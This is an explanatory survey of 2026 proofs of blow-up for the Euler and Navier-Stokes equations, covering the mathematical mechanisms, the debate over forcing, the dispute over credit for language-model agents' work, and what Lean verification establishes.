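Most of the proof shows that the real flow follows the model closely enough. Shkoller splits the motion of each particle into a smooth part, which comes from distant vorticity, and a singular part, which comes from the core. The smooth part changes J by no more than a constant factor, so only the singular part can make J fall to zero. One error in the core would accumulate like the integral of 1/J, which diverges as J falls to zero. He removes this error by labelling fluid on the axis according to where it entered rather than where it is now.

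### Why pressure does not stop the compression

When fluid converges on a plane, pressure can build up and push back. If there were no pressure, each particle would keep its speed while its distance from the plane shrank, and the driver would obey dD/dt = D². Part of the pressure effect depends only on the flow at the stagnation point itself and takes away exactly half of this growth. The rest, Π, depends on the flow everywhere:

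dD/dt = ½D² + Π

Pressure can prevent the blow-up only if Π is negative and its magnitude reaches ½D². Shkoller proves that, once J is small enough, Π is never below −β · ½D² for some constant β less than 1. The driver's growth rate is then at least a fixed positive multiple of its square, so the driver becomes infinite in finite time.

If D is proportional to J^(3α−1), the clock equation gives dD/dt = (1 − 3α) · ½D², so pressure cancels a fraction 3α of the compression. At α = 0.01 that fraction is 3%, so Elgindi could treat pressure as a small correction. It rises to 60% at α = 0.2 and 90% at α = 0.3, and at the threshold α = 1/3 pressure cancels all of the compression. A proof that covers the whole range therefore has to calculate the pressure accurately.

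Vorticity compresses the fluid most effectively when it lies about 55° from the axis. The factor that weights each region's contribution to Π changes sign at the same angle. Shkoller chose a starting flow whose vorticity covers this angle and avoids the middle plane. He treats the fact that the two angles coincide only as a guide, because the pressure depends on the flow at every angle.

To prove the estimate, Shkoller first considers vorticity that is proportional to r^α and does not vary with height. The pressure calculation then reduces to a single boundary-value problem in the angle σ, whose solution supports the estimate. The actual vorticity varies with height, but slowly on a logarithmic scale. He therefore splits the variation into waves in the logarithm of height, solves a similar problem for each frequency, and shows that only a small part of the vorticity lies at frequencies where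 the estimate could fail.

### The same mechanism above the threshold

Avadanei (2026) runs the argument in reverse in *A Conditional Lagrangian Clock Barrier at the C^{1,1/3} Threshold for Axisymmetric Euler*. For α of 1/3 or more, he shows that the clock of a suitable flow obeys

dJ/dt ≥ −B J − C J^(3α)

where C is a constant and the integral of B over time is finite. Since J is then between 0 and 1 and 3α is at least 1, J^(3α) is no larger than J. The clock therefore cannot fall faster than exponentially, and so it cannot reach zero in a finite time. A more general version of the theorem follows the smallest stretching factor at any point of the fluid and so does not assume that the collapse happens on the axis.

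A "suitable" flow must meet several conditions. For example, near the point of interest, the fluid must move almost as it would under a linear map, and the stretching must not become much stronger in one sideways direction than in the other. Avadanei proves that every flow of the relevant smoothness meets these conditions for a short time, but he only assumes that they continue to hold.

Avadanei points out that his result adds no new cases to the known regularity theorems. Mathematicians already knew, without needing his conditions, that finite-energy flows with α of 1/3 or more do not blow up. His result helps explain why the threshold is 1/3. The depletion that slows Shkoller's collapse when α is below 1/3 is enough to prevent it when α is 1/3 or more, so the threshold comes from the mechanism of the collapse as well as from the older proofs.

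### Distance from the prize problem

Shkoller's blow-up needs no wall and has finite energy, two features that the prize problem requires, but its starting data are not smooth. The threshold is at α = 1/3, whereas a smooth swirl-free flow behaves like α = 1, where the clock slows down long before it gets near zero. Better estimates could not extend the mechanism to smooth data, because the regularity theorems rule that out. A blow-up from smooth data would need something new, such as swirl or a flow without axial symmetry.

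The other obstacle is friction, which Howlett wrote would probably destroy this blow-up. It certainly would in a flow with this symmetry, since mathematicians have known since 1968 that axisymmetric Navier-Stokes flow without swirl stays smooth. Shkoller told Scientific American that he still expects his key insight to carry over to the Navier-Stokes equations, but his theorem does not address whether it will.

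### How Shkoller describes the discovery

Shkoller, a surfer, traces his proof to a wave he imagined while injured. He told Scientific American that imagining it convinced him that people searching for a self-similar shape were missing what mattered, because a wave keeps its form while the water in it is constantly replaced. He compares his construction to a film in which every frame brings in "an entirely new cast".

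This image has a clear counterpart in the proof, where the fluid that drives the collapse at each moment started at a radius of about J³ and soon leaves. It also fits Shkoller's decision to follow particles instead of describing the flow at fixed positions, so the account plausibly explains why he chose this approach. Howlett reports that Shkoller imagined a feature with infinite velocity, but in the theorem the fluid at the singular point does not move, and the strain and vorticity become infinite instead.

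The account is weaker evidence about human intuition in general. It is one person's recollection, told to a journalist months later, and readers cannot separate what Shkoller learned on the water from what he learned in decades of work on fluid equations. *Surfing the Singularity* (Watry, 2024), a profile for the University of California, Davis, had already described the tools he was developing to study how shock waves form. He also did not have to guess the theorem. The conjecture, the formal model and Hou's simulations all pointed to blow-up below 1/3, but nobody had a way to prove it. Two other groups then found their own proofs, and nothing in their papers suggests that they needed the image of a wave.

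It is also unclear whether Shkoller used AI. His acknowledgements mention only a grant from the US National Science Foundation, and Howlett's article mentions no AI tools in his work. By contrast, Constantin and colleagues stated that they wrote their February paper without AI.

### Reception and checking

Specialists praised the work. Chen calls it "remarkable" and Avadanei calls it a "major breakthrough". Both treat the theorem as proved, as do Shao and colleagues. But citing a theorem is a much weaker test than checking its proof, and a complete check would take a lot of work because a revised version of the paper is more than 180 pages long.

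Two other proofs, one by Chen and one by Shao and colleagues, independently reach Shkoller's main conclusion that swirl-free Euler flows blow up for every α below 1/3. Their methods have little in common with his or with each other's, so the conjecture would remain settled even if his proof contained an error. An error could still affect the parts found only in his proof: the pressure estimate, the collapse of the clock in the real flow, and the blow-up of every flow in an open set.

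### Self-similar flows in the same range

Both other constructions are self-similar. Chen posted his in May 2026, and it starts from the computer-assisted one-dimensional profile. Shao and colleagues used no computer in their paper, dated 23 July. They describe the flow by two functions, the ratio of vorticity to radius and a stream function that encodes the velocity. Given a stream function, they follow the fluid's paths to find the vorticity, then calculate a new stream function from it. A profile is a pair of functions that this cycle leaves unchanged. The hard part was finding a class of functions that the cycle maps into itself and that still captures how the flow behaves near the origin, near the axis and far away. A fixed-point theorem then shows that a profile exists.

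Their profiles are smooth everywhere except at the origin, while Chen's and Shkoller's flows are rough along the whole axis. For each α they also find uncountably many profiles, whose similarity exponents can take any value above some lower limit. The construction works in any dimension d ≥ 3 for α below 1 − 2/d, so the upper limit on α is 1/3 in three dimensions and 1/2 in four.

An exact profile of this kind has infinite energy, so Shao and colleagues cut it off far from the origin and then correct finitely many unstable disturbances. Chen follows a similar procedure, and in both cases only carefully adjusted starting flows are certain to blow up, whereas Shkoller's theorem allows any small change within his class. In Hou's simulations, the self-similar blow-up appeared to become less stable as α increased, which may explain the difference. But the comparison is not exact, because the three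 proofs use different starting flows and different measures of disturbance.

In a section of his introduction, Shkoller argues that a self-similar description breaks down near α = 1/3. He reasons that the core of the blow-up is not a fixed collection of particles, because the flow keeps sweeping fluid away from the axis and drawing in more. This is true of his flow, but it does not rule out a self-similar profile, which specifies the velocity at each rescaled position, whichever particles are there. A standing wave behind a rock in a river keeps its shape while the water in it constantly changes. Fluid also passes through the self-similar profiles of Chen and of Shao and colleagues, which exist for every α below 1/3.

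The claim reflected a real difficulty. Near the threshold, the profile that Hou and his colleague computed becomes very flat in the direction away from the axis, and Chen's similarity exponent grows without limit. The older self-similar proofs relied on a small α and could not reach this range. Shkoller reached it by giving up the fixed profile, and Chen by finding what the profile becomes in the limit. The obstacle was the reliance on small α, which could be removed while keeping self-similarity.

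Shao and colleagues found self-similar blow-ups by hand, in the same class of flows and over the same range as Shkoller. Their result also complicates Howlett's contrast between machines that look for static shapes and a surfer who thinks in terms of change.

For smooth data, however, the September proof of Euler blow-up with a smooth force uses a layer cascade instead of a self-similar profile. Shkoller was therefore right that a blow-up need not keep one shape and that it was worth looking beyond those that do. But a cascade changes as finer layers take over from coarser ones, as Tao (2026) described in a September post. It does not involve Shkoller's mechanism, in which fresh fluid enters a collapsing core.

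## Blow-up driven by a smooth external force

In the layer cascade of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, each new layer is a ripple much finer than the last and starts out extremely weak. The existing flow amplifies it until it contains the steepest changes of velocity in the fluid. That layer then amplifies the next one in the same way, but faster. If the layers' growth times add up to a finite total, infinitely many layers grow within that time and the flow breaks down. The layers do not satisfy the equations of motion exactly, so an external force makes up the difference. The prize problem requires that force to be smooth, which was the hardest condition to meet.

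### How one layer amplifies the next

Tao explains one step of the method with the abstract equation of motion N(u) = f, in which f is the force. Suppose a coarse flow u_lo already solves the equation with a smooth force. Adding a fine ripple u_hi requires the extra force

f_hi = N(u_lo + u_hi) − N(u_lo)

The ripple should be strong enough to make the flow more singular, but the terms on the right must cancel closely enough to keep f_hi tiny.

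Laín-Sanclemente lists the simplifications that make this possible. In a plane sine wave, the fluid moves along the crests, so the ripple does not distort itself. This self-interaction is normally the hardest effect to control. A fine ripple also has little effect on the coarser flow, because its speed is tiny even when its velocity gradient is large. The coarse flow varies so little across the ripple that it only carries, stretches and turns the ripple. Each layer then obeys a few ordinary differential equations for its position, shape and strength, which are far easier to solve than the full equations of motion.

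Alpöge and Buckmaster, in *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing*, work out such a step for a two-dimensional fluid in which warm fluid rises. They start with cold fluid above warm fluid, so that the temperature falls with height at a rate A. Take a ripple of frequency λ in which warm and cold columns stand side by side. If Θ is the size of its temperature variation and Ω the size of its vorticity, then

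dΘ/dt = (A/λ) Ω

dΩ/dt = λΘ

The first equation describes how the ripple's motion lifts warm fluid into colder surroundings, which increases the temperature contrast. The second describes how buoyancy drives the warm columns up past the cold ones, which increases the spin. Together they make the temperature contrast and the spin grow like e^(√A t). The ripple's own temperature gradient is λΘ, so with λ = 10⁶ a temperature variation of 0.001 produces a gradient of 1,000. If A was 1, this gradient can make the next ripple grow about 32 times as fast.

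The ripple also creates a strong shear, which would disturb the next ripple. Alpöge and Buckmaster therefore rotate the ripple and the older temperature gradient together until buoyancy briefly opposes the spin. The vorticity returns to zero, while the steep temperature gradient remains and again has cold fluid on top.

For fluid seeping through a porous medium, the hand-over needs no such steering. In *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing*, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026) switch on each new layer when its stripes are at right angles to those of the previous layer. The older layer's shear amplifies and turns the new stripes. Once the two sets of stripes are nearly parallel, the growth fades and the new layer can amplify the next one.

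### Why the force is easily rough

A toy cascade shows where the roughness comes from. In it, layer n takes time 2⁻ⁿ to grow, so the whole cascade takes 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Each layer's frequency N_n is the square of the previous layer's, starting from 100, and its velocity gradient reaches 8ⁿ. The layer fails to satisfy the equation of motion by N_n^(−3/2), which the force must supply. This error oscillates at the layer's frequency, so each derivative multiplies it by N_n.

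| Layer | Time to grow | Frequency N_n | Velocity gradient | Error | First derivative of error | Second derivative of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 10² | 8 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹ | 10 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 10⁴ | 64 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 10² |
| 3 | 1/8 | 10⁸ | 512 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁴ |
| 4 | 1/16 | 10¹⁶ | 4,096 | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁸ |

The velocity gradient grows like the inverse cube of the time left before blow-up, which is fast enough for a singularity under the Beale-Kato-Majda criterion. Each layer's speed is its gradient divided by its frequency. For layer 4 this is about 4 × 10⁻¹³, so it hardly moves the older layers. Layer 4 can also start with almost no strength. If it grows at a rate of 512 for 1/16 of a time unit, its strength increases by a factor of e³², or about 80 trillion.

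The errors in the table and their first derivatives have finite sums, but the second derivatives grow without limit. The total force is therefore of class C^{1,α} for α below 1/2 and no smoother, even though the force for each layer is smooth. Reducing the error to a higher fixed power of 1/N_n keeps more derivatives bounded, but only finitely many. With an error of N_n^(−10), for example, the eleventh derivative still grows without limit.

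The force becomes smooth if the power increases from layer to layer. If the error in layer n has size N_n^(−n), its k-th derivative has size N_n^(k−n), which falls towards zero extremely fast once n exceeds k. The first k layers contribute a finite amount. This holds for every k, so all the derivatives of the force stay bounded.

Laín-Sanclemente describes how to make the force smoother by adding weaker sublayers that cancel the roughest part of each layer's error. A fixed number of sublayers gives the force a fixed number of derivatives, and increasing the number along the cascade can make the force smooth. In the porous-medium proof of Alpöge and colleagues, each layer receives about 1/β² corrections, where β is a parameter, and these control about 1/(4β) − 10 derivatives of the force. Controlling 10 derivatives therefore takes about 6,400 corrections per layer (β = 1/80), and controlling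 30 takes about 25,600 (β = 1/160).

However, β also sets the steepness of a layer, whose density gradient is roughly N_n^β, so lowering β too quickly would stop the blow-up. Alpöge and colleagues halve β only occasionally and let the frequencies grow so fast that N_n^β still tends to infinity.

### Results up to 2025

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, with several collaborators, had used cascades for five results of this kind by 2025.

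| Equations | Collaborators | External force |
|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional Euler | Fan Zheng | None, but the starting velocity is only C^{1,α} at one point |
| Three-dimensional Euler | None | C^{1,α} for any chosen α below 1/2 |
| Navier-Stokes with much weaker friction | Fan Zheng | C^{1,ε} in space for a small ε, and possibly unbounded in time |
| Porous medium, two dimensions | None | Smooth in space, bounded in time |
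| Boussinesq, two dimensions | Andrés Laín-Sanclemente | C^{1,α} for α below about 0.155 |

The forced Euler theorem dates from 2023. The velocity in that theorem also has limited smoothness before the blow-up, slightly more than three derivatives, as OpenAI notes in its own work on the Euler equations. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) describes the result with friction, which covers only dissipation far weaker than ordinary viscosity.

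The force in the 2024 porous-medium theorem came closest to what the prize problem requires. All its derivatives in space stay bounded, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa remarked that smoothness in time should follow with further work. They made the force smooth in space by increasing the number of corrections as the layers become finer. This method still had to be extended to harder equations, including those with ordinary viscosity.

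### The smooth-force theorems of 2026

In August 2026 Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, working with language models, obtained blow-up with smooth forces for the Boussinesq and Euler equations. On 7 September they released these results together with the porous-medium theorem, which they had proved with Matei Coiculescu. In all three results, the force is smooth in space and time up to and including the moment of blow-up.

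The porous-medium flow fills a periodic square. The Boussinesq flow fills the whole plane and starts at rest, and the forces on it vanish outside a fixed ball. Its temperature stays bounded while the temperature gradient tends to infinity. The Euler flow fills three-dimensional space and is axisymmetric with swirl. Unlike the blow-ups of Shkoller and Chen, it starts from a smooth velocity, and both this initial velocity and the force vanish outside a bounded region.

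Tao thought it very likely that the method would extend to the Navier-Stokes equations. OpenAI announced its proof for those equations the next day. By then Alpöge and Buckmaster also believed they had a proof for Navier-Stokes with weakened friction, but according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they had not yet verified it.

### The core of OpenAI's flow

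OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that, for every positive viscosity, some smooth force makes a fluid at rest reach unbounded speed at time 1. The force acts only in a bounded region and for a limited time, and the kinetic energy stays bounded. Lei and Ren rewrote the proof in two parts to make it easier to follow. They claim no original mathematics but add a new linear model that explains the centre of the flow.

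The singularity forms in a shrinking vortex. Fluid spirals in towards an axis and leaves along it, upwards on one side of a thin layer near the middle and downwards on the other. The incoming fluid carries angular momentum to smaller radii, which makes it spin faster, while friction carries some of that angular momentum back out. If τ is the time left, then up to constant factors

radius = τ^(1/2), length = τ^(1/2−h)

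speed around and along the axis = τ^(−1/2−h), inward speed = τ^(−1/2)

where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. With a millionth of a time unit left, the radius is about 0.001 and the speed between 1,000 and 1,150. The energy of the core is its volume times the square of its speed, or τ^(1/2−3h), which tends to zero.

The radius shrinks slightly faster than the length, so the core becomes more slender. OpenAI's announcement compared it to spaghetti, but the change in shape is very slow. Because h is below 1/100, the ratio of length to radius grows tenfold only after the time left before blow-up has shrunk by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁰.

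Far from the axis, the fluid only circles, more slowly at larger radii, and friction gradually changes its speed. This outer flow satisfies the Navier-Stokes equations exactly and needs no force. The inner flow also satisfies them to leading order. The difficulty is in the ring-shaped zone between the two, which the manuscript calls the annulus. A force that sustained the flow there would have to grow like τ^(−3/2−h), exceeding a billion with a millionth of a time unit left, so it could not be smooth.

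### Pulses that carry the missing momentum

OpenAI's solution lets the fluid itself supply this force. A force in the annulus can act by moving momentum from one thin ring of fluid to another, and the rate of that transport is a stress. The stress must be zero at both edges of the annulus so that no momentum has to come from outside. The construction achieves this by matching five integrals, which govern the pressure, the radial velocity and the stress, between the inner and outer flows.

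Small ripples, or pulses, then carry the momentum. Suppose that in half of a pulse the fluid moves outwards at speed 1 and swirls faster than average by 1, while in the other half it moves inwards at speed 1 and swirls slower than average by 1. The outward velocity and the extra swirl each average to zero, but their product is 1 in both halves, so the pulse carries swirl outwards. In OpenAI's flow the pulses have a speed of about τ^(−1/2−h/2), slightly less than the core's speed. The square of this speed divided by the core's radius is τ^(−3/2−h), the same size as the missing force.

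The pulses draw their energy from the shear in the annulus. A parcel that swirls faster than its surroundings moves outwards, into fluid that turns more slowly, so its excess grows. An exponentially small external force is enough to start each pulse. But the shear also winds the ripple more and more tightly, which strengthens friction until the pulse dies away. New pulses on ever finer scales replace it.

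These pulses can produce only certain stresses, because scaling a pulse's strength by a factor a scales its momentum transport by a², which is never negative. OpenAI uses two families of pulses that carry swirl and vertical momentum in different proportions. If one family carried them in proportion (1, 1) and the other in proportion (1, −1), two units of the first and one of the second would produce (3, 1). Producing (1, 3) would take two units of the first and minus one of the second, which is impossible. A stress is admissible if the two families can supply it with positive amounts everywhere in the annulus.

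Much of the work goes into making the stress admissible. OpenAI adds a fine radial oscillation to the velocity, with amplitude about 1/N and frequency proportional to N. For large N, the oscillation hardly changes the velocity but does change its slope, and therefore the shear that amplifies the pulses. The flow also has a slight upward bias, because with exact mirror symmetry the shear near the middle plane would be too weak to amplify the pulses. Lei and Ren point out that one of the resulting conditions matches a classical criterion for the instability of a columnar vortex.

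The pulses cancel only the largest part of the error. Each cycle of further corrections then multiplies the remaining error by about τ^(h/10). Since h is below 1/100, it takes more than a thousand cycles to gain one factor of τ. Taking a derivative of the force removes some power of τ, but the power removed does not increase with the number of cycles, so enough cycles make any chosen derivative vanish at the singularity.

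Later corrections may require stresses that are not admissible. Lei and Ren explain that the original pulses make these stresses possible too. Changing a pulse of strength a by a small amount b changes its transport by 2ab + b². The main term, 2ab, has the same sign as b, so small corrections can point in any direction.

As in a layer cascade, the number of corrections increases without limit towards the singularity, which makes the force smooth. OpenAI then cuts off the flow far from the singular point, where everything stays smooth. Any smooth flow with the same force and initial state, and with bounded energy, must agree with this one until time 1, so no such flow can continue past that time. This proves alternative C, and a periodic version proves D.

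Laín-Sanclemente counts OpenAI's proof among the layer cascades, whereas Lei and Ren distinguish the two, which fits the manuscript better. In a cascade, the singularity arises because successively finer layers take over from one another. In OpenAI's flow, a single core intensifies, and the pulses only supply the momentum it lacks. Both constructions use an existing flow to amplify fine ripples and a smooth force to absorb the last errors.

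A neural-network search would have rejected OpenAI's profile, even though its core is close to self-similar, because the profile's residual in the annulus is as large as the leading terms of the equation.

### Why the February limits do not exclude this flow

The February theorem on axisymmetric profiles blocks one route to blow-up, in which friction is a vanishing correction to an Euler blow-up. OpenAI's flow does not take that route, because the radius of its vortex shrinks like τ^(1/2), the rate at which friction across the vortex stays as strong as advection. The equations for the core include this friction from the start. Only friction along the axis fades, because the core is longer than it is wide. The flow relies on an interplay between viscosity and motion, which Vicol had told Scientific American a Navier-Stokes blow-up would need.

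The proof of the theorem also fails for OpenAI's flow at the step that requires every ring of fluid around the axis to keep its circulation. Friction changes the circulation in this flow, and so do the pulses, which vary around the axis and carry angular momentum from ring to ring.

The February bound for viscous flow does not rule out this blow-up either. It depends on the integral over time of (∫ |ω|² dx)². For OpenAI's core, the integral over space grows like τ^(−1/2−3h) and its square like τ^(−1−6h), so the integral over time diverges, as it should for a singular flow. Even without the force, the September theorem on flows with an Euler length would not apply, because it assumes the flow has no structure as fine as τ^(1/2), the radius of the core.

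### What an analytic force would rule out

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) showed that this kind of flow depends on its force. The result concerns forces that are real analytic, a stronger condition than smoothness. An analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point, so its values in a small ball determine it everywhere.

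A smooth function need not behave in this way. For example, the function that equals e^(−1/x) for positive x and 0 otherwise is smooth, and all its derivatives at x = 0 are zero, so its Taylor series there is zero although the function is not. OpenAI uses smooth functions of this kind to switch its force and its pulses on and off in small regions, which is impossible with analytic functions. Uniform gravity and a force of zero are both analytic.

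Constantin and colleagues consider flows that share two features with OpenAI's. At each moment before the possible blow-up, the flow is exactly axisymmetric in some ball, however small, around the point where it might become singular. Its average around the axis also grows no faster than the speeds in OpenAI's flow and their first two derivatives. They prove that such a flow stays smooth at that point if the force is analytic in space before the possible blow-up and the force's values and first two derivatives remain bounded.

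Their proof first rules out the pulses. If the force is analytic, so is the velocity at each moment before the blow-up. The difference between the flow and a copy of it rotated about the axis is then analytic too. This difference is zero in the small ball, where the flow is axisymmetric, so it is zero everywhere. The whole flow is therefore axisymmetric and cannot contain pulses that vary around the axis.

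The rest of the proof shows that an axisymmetric flow with these growth rates cannot blow up. As in the earlier work by the same three mathematicians, magnifying the flow near the singular point makes the circulation vanish, here in proportion to τ^h. But friction across the vortex does not vanish, so they can no longer follow the vorticity along the paths of particles. Instead, they use a comparison principle for equations with friction in only some directions to show that the limiting vorticity is zero.

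Simply removing the force from OpenAI's construction cannot produce an unforced blow-up, because a force of zero is analytic. The force is extremely weak near the singularity, where all its derivatives tend to zero faster than any power of the distance, so it does not push the fluid to infinite speed. But it is still necessary in this design, because without it the pulses could not exist alongside an exactly axisymmetric core.

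Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, took this to mean that OpenAI's method could never solve the unforced problem without a completely new idea. That claim is broader than the theorem, which does not cover a core that is only approximately axisymmetric unless the part of the flow that varies around the axis stays bounded along with its first three derivatives. The theorem also does not cover other kinds of blow-up, and in November Alpöge and Buckmaster found one that needs no force.

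### Is the force a loophole?

Howlett reported in the same article, on 21 September, that many experts considered the force unnatural. They had wanted to know whether a fluid can break down through its own motion, and a blow-up caused by a force designed for the purpose does not show whether it can. "The most important problem is unsolved," Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told him, although he accepted that the Clay problem was settled. Martínez-Zoroa agreed that most other groups had been working on the problem without a force.

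The reply is that Fefferman's description of the problem has allowed a smooth force in alternatives C and D since 2000, so OpenAI did not exploit an oversight. Córdoba added that every known fluid is under some external force. This is a good reason to include a force in the equations, but it does little to defend this particular one, which has to switch ripples on and off at ever finer scales. Gravity does not do that, and the theorem of Constantin and colleagues shows that a uniform gravitational field could not replace the force in OpenAI's construction.

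Fefferman raised no objection to the force in his comments to Quanta Magazine. "I was thrilled that the problem was solved," he said, and he called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. He also said that a blow-up without walls is more interesting because then "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". His official description of the problem excludes walls but permits an external force, although one could make the same argument for excluding the force.

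The two sides therefore disagree more about which question matters than about what OpenAI proved. The forced blow-up shows that viscosity does not always keep a fluid smooth, even when the force on it is smooth. But many specialists considered the unforced problem, in alternatives A and B, to be the real one.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's September statement described the problem as one about the existence and smoothness of solutions and did not mention the force. The institute also hoped that analysis of the work would bring "waves of new human understanding".

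The institute has not yet awarded the prize, and an early award was never likely. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, the rules require publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize. The rules also allow the institute to recognise earlier work on which a solution crucially depends, and to recommend a share of the award for its authors. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quoted this rule the day after the institute's first statement and imagined the prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

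## How language models produced the forced proofs, and how they were checked

Alpöge and Buckmaster spent about a year on their forced proofs. OpenAI produced its own in less than a week with thousands of agents, which are language models that work through long tasks by themselves. In both cases, a computer had confirmed a proof before mathematicians had fully understood it.

### Alpöge and Buckmaster's year

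In the statement he released with the papers, Buckmaster describes most of that year as slow. He and Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, worked through the literature, improved preliminary results, and eventually obtained a blow-up with a smooth force for the porous-medium equations. The breakthrough came on 15 August, when they obtained the same for the Boussinesq and Euler equations. By 22 August they had verified the Euler proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument.

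The two used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, mainly with the model GPT-5.6 Sol. They later added the newer Astra model, but only for write-ups and auditing their arguments. Buckmaster calls the work a purely personal collaboration, with no involvement by either employer, and says he paid for his group's tools from his research funds. According to TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, wrote that the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models on the Euler proof. The statement does not mention internal models.

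Alpöge describes the work as "mostly me and claude having a good time yoloing random stuff in the corner" in a post collected in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026).

Buckmaster writes that the first proof Alpöge sent him was "the most horrendous I have ever read". After the Lean check confirmed that the proof was correct, the two worked around the clock for about two weeks to understand it and make it readable. They had wanted several more weeks, but rumours about their work led them to publish early. Buckmaster apologises for the write-up and calls the Euler paper "AI slop".

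Buckmaster also says that the programme came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who had been developing it for years, and not from him, Alpöge or a language model. He and Alpöge chose that method and set out to make its force smooth, with what he calls "a great deal of help" from the models. He thinks the most important point is that a mathematician and a language model can now do all this in a month. That month followed most of a year spent on the literature and on easier equations, so it is a better measure of the last stage than of the whole project.

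### OpenAI's five days

OpenAI says its effort began on Tuesday 1 September, when its staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. The company had been training a new model since 28 August and decided to try it on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few other well-known ones. The agents worked in groups. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group.

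| Task | System | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Euler blow-up without an external force | Internal model | Nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours |
| Navier-Stokes blow-up with a smooth force | Internal model, updated during the effort | About 10,000 agents at once, 2.7 million messages, 130 billion tokens of output |
| All problems together | Internal model | 4.9 million messages, 300 billion tokens of output |
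| Formal proof in Lean | GPT-6 Astra | 17 hours |

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The finished Navier-Stokes proof is 166 pages long, so by a rough estimate the agents wrote several hundred thousand times as much text as the proof contains.

Press reports often combine two of OpenAI's figures into one claim. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, for example, reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the equations for 88 hours. OpenAI counts the 88 hours from the launch of the first agents, on any problem, to the Navier-Stokes proof on Saturday 5 September. It moved agents to Navier-Stokes only after seeing the Euler proof, which took about 50 hours. The concentrated effort on Navier-Stokes therefore lasted at most about 38 hours, although some groups had been working on it since the start.

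Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a similar figure from a call with OpenAI's executives. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) published an estimate of the same order on his weblog. He calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which would put the Navier-Stokes share at about $6.5 million. The internal model may cost more or less to run.

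### What OpenAI's staff supplied

On 6 September, Bubeck wrote to Alpöge that an internal model had produced the proof "with very little human input". Buckmaster disputes this. He writes that in calls that day, OpenAI first told him it had simply given the model the problem statement. Corrections from Bubeck's colleagues then showed, he says, that a whole team had worked on the problem, tried easier problems first and used Codex to write the prompt they showed him.

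OpenAI's account, published two days later, supports much of Buckmaster's description. Staff chose the problems and divided the four versions of the prize question among groups of agents. Some groups received A and B, in which the fluid stays smooth, and others C and D, in which it breaks down. Staff added the Euler problem as an easier test. When the agents solved it, staff judged Navier-Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it and gave them the Euler proof.

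They also encouraged different groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex to collect each group's most useful insights and passed these on to the others. The group that found the proof received such guidance. "Our role was like a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups," the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts said in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

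People seem to have managed the work. Bubeck says that nobody on his team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and that they could not meaningfully contribute to the mathematics. The insights they passed between groups came from the agents, and a language model helped select them. People decided which problems deserved more computing power and when to pool results. Those decisions mattered, because the Euler proof prompted the large effort on Navier-Stokes. An early Scientific American report, *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, said that the model finished the job with a single prompt, which cannot be right.

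The OpenAI manuscript lists only the company as its author, so it does not help to separate these contributions. The note *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), signed "A worried Belgian researcher", objects that this hides who devised the strategy and what the agents did. Its author argues that even when a machine writes an essential part of the proof, people choose the problem, organise the agents and select from their output, and that a paper should identify those people.

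### What a Lean check establishes

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, which can take months for a paper of this length. Both groups also had formal proofs in Lean. Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that OpenAI posted its formal proof at the same time as the readable one. He writes that producing such proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently.

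A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or theorems already proved. An author may write in a paper that a series of errors clearly has a finite sum, but in Lean the author must supply a bound for each error and name the theorem that makes the sum finite. The kernel applies the same test whoever wrote the proof, so it rejects a false step from a language model even if the step looks plausible.

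In Chen and Hou's computer-assisted proof, people still have to check the reasoning that turns the computer's inequalities into a theorem, whereas in a complete Lean proof the computer checks all the reasoning.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement in the file matches what the mathematicians set out to prove. As Quanta Magazine notes, people still have to confirm that the two are equivalent.

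A small omission in the formal statement of a famous problem can make it trivial. Suppose that a formal version of alternative C omitted the requirement that the starting velocity be incompressible. Someone could then choose a starting velocity that flows outwards from a point in every direction. No incompressible flow can begin this way, so no solution exists, and the "breakdown" is proved in a line. Lean would accept the proof because it correctly proves the formal statement, even though that statement is not alternative C.

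Lean's conventions can cause subtler errors. Mathlib, its main mathematical library, defines a function's derivative to be 0 wherever the derivative doesn't exist, which is convenient for writing proofs. But a formal statement that included the equations of motion without requiring smoothness might count some meaningless flows as solutions.

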